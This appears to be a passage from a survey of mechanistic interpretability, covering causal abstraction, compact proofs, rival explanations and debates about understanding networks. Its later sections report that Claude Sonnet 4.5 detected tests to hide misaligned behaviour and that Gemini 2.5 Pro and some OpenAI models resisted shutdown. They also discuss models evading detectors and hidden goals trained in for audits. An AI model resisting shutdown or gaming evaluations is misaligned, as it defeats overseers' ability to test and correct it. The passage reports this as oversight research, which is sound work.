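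*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items. The network has to determine whether the question "are the first two equal?" has the same answer as "are the last two equal?" For red, red, blue, green, the answers are yes and no, so the correct output is "different". A second input begins with red, blue, so its first answer is no. If the algorithm stores the answer for the first pair as a variable, copying its value from the second input into the first changes yes to no. Both answers are then no, and the output should become "same".

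The researchers make the equivalent swap in the network. They run it on the second input, save the activations that supposedly hold the first answer, and insert them while the network processes the first input. Then they check whether the output becomes "same". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. On this task, a useless map would score about 50 per cent.

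The test is hard to pass because the algorithm predicts a specific new answer for every swap, as the Dallas explanation did when researchers replaced Texas with California. But the result depends on the map. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, a program adjusts the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Proving a bound on accuracy

All these tests use samples of inputs, so an explanation could fail on an input nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove that a network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least a certain figure.

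Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of sequences right. Running a network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, would prove its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. The researchers asked whether such understanding would allow a shorter proof.

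The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 11, 12, 13, the 13 gets about 71 per cent of the attention. In 12, 12, 12, 13, it gets only 53 per cent, which is still more than the three 12s get together.

Sequences with repeated numbers like this are the key to a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design gets certain simple sequences right, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also get the related sequences with four different numbers right. The proof then has to check only the simple ones. They shortened it further by using the attention pattern to treat smaller numbers in groups:

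| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group smaller numbers and bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for adding parts that vary by different amounts | 2 million | 34.9% |

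The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred independent errors, each of size 0.01. They will mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total of 1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several of the network's matrices separately. The actual errors were small, but the worst possible combination of errors was so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. An explanation that works very well in practice can therefore score poorly when it is tested by proof.

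The score follows the quality of the explanation to some extent. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally better when the simplified description of attention fitted the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of explanations found by other means. So far the main demonstration is on one-layer networks with a very simple task, and Gross and colleagues say they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from their proofs.

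### Too many explanations

An explanation can pass a strict test and still have rivals that pass it too. Méloux and colleagues looked for such rivals in networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including these:

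(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer but compute it through different steps. When both inputs are 1, for example, "A or B" is 1, while both intermediate steps of the second formula are 0.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits and then asked what each one computes. They found 85 circuits that get every answer right on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in all. They then started from the two formulas and looked for places in the network that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

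One reason for the large numbers is that a neuron outputs a range of values, while a logical step is either 0 or 1, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. If a neuron adds the two inputs, it outputs 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off of 0.5 it looks like "A or B", and with a cut-off of 1.5 it looks like "A and B". Sometimes both readings fit the rest of the network.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with formulas. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, but this effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

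XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. Many candidates that would disagree on the modular addition network's 12,769 inputs can agree on four. Méloux and colleagues also accepted a circuit if it worked alone, without checking that it was complete. A completeness check would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. But the 159 matches had already passed a test with interventions, so weak criteria for circuits can't be the whole problem.

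### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction has a more general weakness. Sutter and colleagues proved that it can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task if there is no limit on how complicated the map may be. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network solves the task.

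This result is possible because a sufficiently complicated map can recover the entire input from the activations if every input produces different ones. The map can then apply the algorithm to that input and choose activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer, so the map itself performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two names, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, of which only the two largest had learned the task. The proposed algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they could match this algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect even when the models' weights were random. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these experiments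 suggest that the problem also occurs in networks that don't.

The flexible map failed, however, when trained on one set of names and tested on another. A simpler map, limited to rotating the activations, behaved more as hoped. Its accuracy rose roughly in step with the largest model's as that model learned the task.

### What to do about rival explanations

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers already use only rotations, which makes sense if networks represent properties as directions. But a network that stores a variable in a more complicated form will fail the test even if it uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that even the simple map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. They advise choosing the map case by case. Whichever map they choose, researchers can try the same kind on an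 untrained network. If it does equally well there, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

Another remedy is to require several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity alone never narrowed the possible explanations to one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it at several levels of description, as cognitive neuroscientists do.

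Researchers could also accept that a network has more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrange's way or Hamilton's. The two describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. The comparison only partly fits, because Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions agree on every possible experiment, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the experiments done so far. Someone who edits the network based on one explanation may then find that the other would have predicted the result better.

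As a compromise, Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers claim only what all the surviving explanations have in common. If every working circuit for a task includes a certain neuron, researchers can say that the neuron is part of the mechanism without choosing between the circuits. How much they need to know depends on what they want to do. They may be able to steer a model's behaviour once they find a group of dimensions that together represent several related concepts, but to change a single fact they would have to separate those concepts.

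### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

A microprocessor is a useful test of research methods because engineers already know how it works. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a simulated MOS 6502, the chip used in several early home computers and game consoles, as if it were an unknown brain. They treated three video games that it ran, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

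Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and found some that were necessary for only one of the games. These transistors perform basic operations, such as parts of addition, that happen to matter more for one game than another, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. The researchers also measured how the transistors' activity correlated with the picture's brightness and with the activity of other transistors. They found plenty of structure in the data, but none of the analyses revealed how the chip processes information.

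The study shows how misleading a real causal effect can be. The interventions were precise and the results were repeatable, but "needed for Donkey Kong" was the wrong description of what the transistors do, and nobody could have used it to build a replacement for that part of the chip. The study doesn't show that similar methods must fail on neural networks, where researchers can start from a hypothesis about the algorithm and test it by replacement.

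### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. The next larger network they have studied in depth has 432 weights, and they do not fully understand it.

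These three networks belong to a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of neurons after each:

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC sets an unusual standard. An explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by deduction from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. For the smallest network, this is possible with a little algebra. Given two numbers x₀ and x₁, the network chooses between the positions according to the sign of

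a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, the sign would always show correctly which number is smaller. In four of the regions, the differences between them do no harm. In the other two, they match to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in a thin sliver between its own boundary and the correct one. The sliver takes up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one case in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

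One way to judge such an estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with random sampling. Its average error over many similar networks should be no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computing. This standard is hard to meet because sampling is already accurate. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random trials typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the truth.

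ARC's stricter criterion, called surprise accounting, measures how much of the network's success is still a coincidence after the explanation. Each fact about the weights that the explanation assumes adds to the total, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The explanation of the smallest network needs 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the harmless regions, and 22 for the close matches in the other two, for a total of 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights, and considers 40 a plausible figure for that number.

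Checking every region soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the network with 432 weights, the researchers looked for features instead. They found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and that others compute the maximum with a different number left out. This suits the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out either of the others leaves it at 9.

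The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons, while the trained one has 16, and they could match only 5 of those 16 to the idea. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. Volunteers online have since proposed roles for more neurons, partly by fitting formulas to the neurons' activations. That doesn't meet the standard, which requires deriving the formulas from the weights.

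Many laboratories would already accept what ARC knows about this network as a good explanation. It falls short of the standard here, which requires an account of the network's mistakes as well as its successes, including how often the mistakes happen. ARC concedes that "interpretability" may not be the right name for its approach, since an estimate can be correct without being readable. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described matching the accuracy of sampling as surprisingly difficult, even for networks with only dozens to hundreds of weights.

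### Rules for drawing conclusions

In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defined a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability by four properties. It must concern the network itself rather than the product built around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, give the chain of causes that leads to the output, and be possible to refute by experiment. The definition excludes a plausible story that merely satisfies a user. But it would not have helped Méloux and colleagues choose between their thousands of explanations, because all of these could meet it.

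Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match the wording of a claim to the evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has correlation on the lowest rung, the average effect of an intervention on the next, and what would have happened in a particular case at the top. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond their evidence. That figure depends on how they ranked words such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely.

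They regard claims on the top rung as very hard to verify, which seems too pessimistic for simple cases in networks. Anyone with a model's weights can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Claims that a component is necessary are still hard to verify, because researchers have to say which other components may compensate for its absence and which they are holding fixed.

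Hu and colleagues draw on the longer experience of neuroscience. They start from the warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it, since different ways of disrupting a model can make different components look important. They then propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, scientists can still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it, so a study of single neurons could miss it.
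2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. A researcher should state the operation she thinks it performs, and predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and then reconsider the choice of unit.

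An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, neurons in both halves of a motor area are active. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Each half can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other. Experiments on one half alone could not have shown this. Similar experiments could also reveal the backup paths that language models seem to have for recalling facts.

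The fifth principle is the most relevant to the problem of rival explanations. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the components that carried out a model's algorithm changed but the algorithm stayed much the same. They also cite studies in which separately trained autoencoders found different features but the same overall subspaces. In such cases the algorithm or the subspace is a better candidate for the mechanism than any single component or feature. By the same reasoning, the circles are among the most secure parts of the explanation of modular addition, because both sides of that dispute find them.

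## Arguments over what counts as understanding an AI system

Two researchers who agree on every measurement of a network can still disagree about whether anyone understands it. One may want an explanation of its parts, while the other may be satisfied with a reliable way to control it. Other researchers want a law that predicts the results of training, and some doubt that a network the size of Claude has any explanation a person could follow.

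The neuroscientist David Marr sorted such demands into three levels in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers what physically carries out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which adds prices because shoppers expect the same bill whatever order the items come in. It could represent the prices in Arabic or Roman numerals, which need different procedures, and an engineer could build it from cogs or transistors.

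Researchers can describe the modular addition network at all three of Marr's levels. At the computational level it adds numbers modulo 113, at the algorithmic level it uses angles on circles, and at the implementation level it is a set of weights. For a language model, they have all the weights, but the algorithm is mostly unknown, and "it predicts the next token" is a poor computational description because it fits a table of word pairs just as well. Marr's levels also leave out how a system came to compute what it does, which is a large omission for networks that nobody designed. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the levels with Marr, later proposed adding learning to them.

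### Knowing the mechanism

Chris Olah argued that people need to know a network's mechanism in *Interpretability* (2021), a call for research proposals, and again in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People need to know what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried, including whether it will ever do certain things, such as manipulate its users.
2. Tests cover few of the possible inputs, and people write them to look for problems they have already thought of.
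3. The same weights produce the model's behaviour on tested and untested inputs, so someone who knew the algorithm in them could work out both.
4. People therefore need to know the algorithm.

The second premise is hard to dispute. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a model passes 10,000 random tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a billion questions a day could still fail on nearly 300,000 of them. Even this bound holds only if users' questions resemble the tests. A model that misbehaves only after a certain phrase, or that behaves well because it detects a test, could pass all 10,000.

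Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software and deal with it partly by reading the code. Olah wants auditors to be able to read networks in the same way. As a precedent, he cites an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers found neurons for religions, mental health and other attributes that tests for bias seldom cover. A neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely.

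He also suggested three ways to tell when people fully understand a network. The first is to describe every neuron and prove, layer by layer, that the weights turn the neurons described in one layer into those described in the next. The second is to explain every weight. For example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector in InceptionV1 should be positive at the bottom of the picture, because cars have wheels there. The third is to write working weights by hand from the theory, without consulting the original. Olah thought researchers had roughly met all three standards for InceptionV1's curve-detecting circuits, which have about 50,000 weights, but that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

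Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the same ambition in December 2025, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements. Each run provides a few bits of information, which can add up to a misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a debugger often finds that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao adds that a safety method found by trial and error may stop working at any time, and that people who don't know why it worked can't tell when it will stop.

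Gao's main evidence comes from networks that OpenAI trained to be easier to read, introduced in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models with a similar loss. The circuits could do the tasks alone, and the models did badly without them. Gao says that half a dozen channels and neurons can now explain behaviour roughly as complex as that of Kevin Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit. By comparison, that circuit's 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao also says that a person can often fully understand one of the new circuits in a day.

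In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* extended this to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. This is close to Olah's second standard, though the models were built to meet it.

Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can think of, so they use weaker ones. He takes this as a good sign, because it leaves a clear direction for improvement.

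One reader who commented on the essay thought the goal unattainable because models absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold. The reader added that examining only the part of a model that bears on a question isn't enough, because one must also show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides the answer. Olah gave a partial reply to the problem of size, which was that people can understand a huge database without reading every entry if they know how it is organised. Features often come in families that can be described together. For example, some language models have neurons of the form "token X in language Y", and one description covers them all.

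However, someone who knows how a database is organised may still miss a false entry. A single exception would disprove the claim that a model will never manipulate anyone. Sparse circuits show how a model does something, but Olah's argument also requires proof that no other part of the model can do it. Nobody has come close to proving this for a language model. Olah suggests that such claims could be supported by using a complete list of features to cover all of a model's behaviour, but he calls this approach vague and highly speculative.

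### Partial understanding judged by use

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, explains why they gave it up. Their ultimate goal is for advanced AI to turn out well, and they think researchers have already helped with this while understanding very little of the models involved. Complete understanding still looks far off, because autoencoders leave persistent errors, networks compensate for interventions, and a model that writes long chains of reasoning and uses tools is much more complicated than a single pass through its layers. They conclude that researchers should measure their understanding by what it lets them do on "proxy tasks", which stand in for problems they expect with future systems.

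Their leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found misaligned behaviour at a rate of 0 per cent, but this was misleadingly low because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The team did not need to know how the model recognised tests to do this. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better.

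In another case, DeepMind's researchers studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. From its written reasoning, the researchers suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence over everything else, it always complied. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. The diagnosis seems right for Gemini, but the prompt experiment alone couldn't show how far it would apply to other models.

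A proxy task can also measure understanding directly. In one exercise, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Nanda's team think such tasks would have saved them a lot of time in 2024. They had judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but nobody could say how accurate they needed to be. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with new kinds of data, which proved mostly false when they tested it.

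The Sonnet audit also shows the weak point of their position. The 8 per cent could be how Sonnet behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or the subtraction itself could have caused the bad behaviour. Nanda's team acknowledge in a footnote that the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment. They doubt it does, but say researchers have to check for such things. Checking requires asking what the direction does inside the model, which is a question about mechanism. Their best answer is that this is a small question, with a specific alternative to rule out, and that researchers can settle it without reverse engineering Sonnet.

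A method that works without anyone knowing why may also have blind spots that nobody knows about. In a summary of a July 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin reports Nanda's view that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be a real help, alongside other techniques. Suppose a detector catches each suspicious thought with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. It would then completely miss a scheme that takes five such thoughts about once in 3,000 attempts. But if the detector always misses one kind of thought, it will miss every scheme made only of that kind. A commenter on Gao's essay added that developers who train a model against a detector encourage it to hide whatever the detector looks for. Knowledge of the mechanism might show where the blind spots are.

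Some critics instead object to the effect on science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the benefits of mechanics or evolutionary theory, let alone planned for them to arrive within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers must always beat simpler tools on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it taught anyone anything. Nanda's team accept that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but they think too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

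### Whether anyone needs to look inside

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further than Nanda's team in "Against Interpretability" (2020). She argued that people want interpretable systems to achieve other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and can often achieve those ends in other ways. For example, a bank that worries about bias in its lending model can compare the model's decisions for different groups of customers. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* raises a similar doubt about using interpretability for AI safety.

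Krishnan's argument works well where people can tell from the outputs whether they have achieved their goal, as the bank can. It works less well for deception, where people have reason to doubt even outputs that look exactly like success, as Sonnet's perfect score on Anthropic's tests did.

Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022), she argues that opacity is often a smaller obstacle to the second than people assume. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help doctors understand the disease because they have independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected to it. Another network supposedly detected sexual orientation from photographs of faces, but the evidence for any such connection is weak. Someone who traced every circuit in that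 network would learn what it responds to, but not whether this has anything to do with sexual orientation. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

She was writing about models of the world, but her point also applies to explanations of networks. An attribution graph is itself a model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a clear graph helps people understand Haiku only if they have evidence that connects the two. The swap from Texas to California provided some of that evidence for the Dallas question.

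### Starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the search for mechanisms in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists study such systems through their large-scale properties. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributes. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that AI researchers should likewise study representations spread across many neurons. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find the pattern of activity for a property such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken it. Persona directions are closely related to this method.

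They support this with several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of sentences and a different one in another. DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they had identified did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent".

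Interpretability research has had some practical benefits, so that criticism is too harsh. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for tracing an image network's decisions to find a design that outperformed competing networks. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, later helped engineers improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. But these engineering benefits don't show that anyone understands a large model.

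The comparison with weather also partly supports the other side. Meteorologists can rely on temperature and pressure because physicists know how these depend on molecules, and therefore when the usual relations fail. Olah's example is the ideal gas law, which works well until the gas condenses, and predicting condensation requires a theory of molecules. Nobody has a comparable theory of when a direction for honesty will stop tracking honesty. The misalignment direction from insecure code failed in this way, since removing it made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse.

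Researchers who work from the top down can also find what they expect even when it is not there. Olah points out that in an image network, a layer with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes comes just before the layer that detects dog heads. A probe will find a "dog head" representation in the earlier layer because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head so well, even though the network has not yet combined them.

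Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves warn that any explanation short enough to grasp will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against a short list of circuits, but a single number for honesty leaves out even more. They can answer that developers don't need a complete explanation if they can change a representation and check that the model behaves better. That answer is close to Nanda's position and has the same problem with blind spots.

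### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The dispute between top-down and bottom-up approaches depends partly on an idea of mechanism that many philosophers of science don't share. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. The parts can be of any size. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and a part at one level, such as a firing neuron, has its own mechanism one level down. Studying large-scale representations is therefore compatible with looking for mechanisms, and the paper rejects the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist on these grounds.

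On this view, an investigator has to begin with the behaviour she wants to explain, because that determines which parts are relevant. Explaining how a heart pumps blood involves the muscle, the valves and the electrical signals that time the beat, while explaining the sound it makes involves mainly the valves snapping shut. Similarly, the "Texas" features are parts of the mechanism by which Haiku answers "Austin", but have little to do with how it puts the verb in the right place.

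Williams and colleagues conclude that a network need not have one true set of parts. Autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into fewer or more features. This may be like choosing whether to describe a body by its organs or its cells, though many researchers treat it as a failure to find the real features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are closer to the traditional view. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that the fit between an explanation and a network is well defined.

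These views are easier to combine than they look. Several ways of dividing a network into parts can all be useful, and each can still be right or wrong about what happens when someone intervenes on one of the parts. But pluralism doesn't justify accepting all of the thousands of rival explanations found for one small XOR network. Accounts that describe different levels can both be true, but not if they predict different results from the same intervention.

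Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge its safety. But they call for more mechanistic research, which would coordinate many methods, as life scientists do, to find out how the whole system is organised.

### A theory of training

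All the positions so far concern a finished network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think the missing piece is a theory of how training produces one. They point out that researchers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights, and can record every number at every step. Training is hard to understand because it is complex, but physicists have often dealt with complex systems by finding simple laws for aggregates. Simon and colleagues see such laws emerging for training, including scaling laws and a way of choosing training settings on a small network so that they also suit a much larger one. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would predict average behaviour accurately and leave out most details.

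They also point to networks that are simple enough to solve exactly. One kind, the deep linear network, has several layers but no nonlinear function between them. The smallest has two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input by both. If the right answer is always s times the input, training has to reduce the error ½(s − uv)². When the two weights start out equal, their product p = uv changes at the rate

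dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is small, the first factor keeps the change slow, and as p approaches s, the second factor slows it to a stop. Suppose s is 1 and p starts at 0.001. At time 1, p is still below 0.01. It reaches half its final value at about time 3.5 and is above 0.99 by time 6. If s is 4 instead, p reaches half its final value at about time 1.0. A larger network of this kind, started from small weights, learns strong patterns before weak ones, and learns each after a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Anyone who knows the patterns can calculate the timing before training begins.

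That last condition is the obstacle for language models, because nobody can list the patterns in human text or say how strong each one is. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has found a simple description of real data, a gap Tao had pointed out earlier.

Simon and colleagues compare the present to the age of steam. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt patented a major improvement to it in 1769. Sadi Carnot asked what limits the work that any engine can get from heat only in 1824. His answer, in the form later physicists gave it, is that the efficiency can't exceed 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is about 21 per cent. Engineers who knew every part of their engines did not know this limit, and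 could not have found it by studying the parts more closely.

The comparison is a good argument that a list of parts can leave out something important, but it also shows what a general theory leaves out. Thermodynamics doesn't explain why one boiler burst and the one beside it held. Likewise, a law for the average behaviour of trained networks would not explain why a particular model lied to a particular user. Olah most wants guarantees about the worst case, while Simon and colleagues prefer accurate averages. They therefore propose a division of labour, with learning mechanics as the physics of networks and interpretability as their biology. The analysis of why frequencies compete in the modular addition network is a small example of combining the two.

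Unlike AI developers, engine builders had also designed every part and knew what it was for. People remember the steam engine partly because a theory eventually explained how it worked, so its history shows that a theory can follow a technology by a century but is no evidence that one will follow for AI.

### Networks with no short explanation

Some networks may be impossible to explain in terms a person could grasp. AI Frontiers quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, as saying in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago. Yoshua Bengio, another founder, has voiced similar doubts that any sufficiently complicated machine can be fully explained. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte, could capture what a leading model does, nobody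 would have needed a model whose weights take up terabytes.

The last step holds for a description that must reproduce everything a model does. A paragraph can't contain Angela Merkel's mother tongue, Ronaldo's clubs and a billion other facts. But it might describe how the model looks up such facts, just as a page can explain how a library's catalogue works without listing the books. The argument from size therefore rules out a short description that could replace the model, but it doesn't settle whether most of the model's answers have short explanations.

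Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has a deeper reason for doubt. He calls a process computationally irreducible if, as in Bedau's weak emergence, nobody can find its result much faster than by running it. His favourite example, Rule 30, generates rows of black and white cells, in which each new cell depends only on three cells in the row before. The column below a single black starting cell looks random, and nobody has found a much faster way to work out its later entries. In a 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram suggested that training fits together whatever pieces of computation are useful, much as a mason builds a wall from irregular stones. If so, there is no general reason why the result should have an explanation that people can follow.

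A single pass through a language model takes a fixed number of steps, so irreducibility is a greater threat when a model writes thousands of tokens or acts in the world. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that, because of irreducibility, someone who had decoded an agent's entire network might still have to run it in its environment to predict its behaviour. The essay accepts that a coarse description might still allow reliable predictions.

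Some things about an irreducible system can still be known for certain. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described idealised billiard balls that could carry out any computation by bouncing off one another and off fixed walls. No general shortcut predicts where the balls will be after a million collisions, but it is easy to see that the number of balls never changes. If "this model never deceives its users" were a property of this kind, people could establish it without being able to follow the model's reasoning. Nobody knows whether any property that matters for safety is like this.

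No one has shown that a large language model is irreducible, either. The only evidence is that people have mostly failed to find short explanations, just as they once failed to find one for the network that multiplies modulo 113. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* points to the structure that researchers have already found and rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, though Goodfire's business depends on that view being right. Both sides are extrapolating from the results so far.

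### A calculator, an oracle and an unreadable proof

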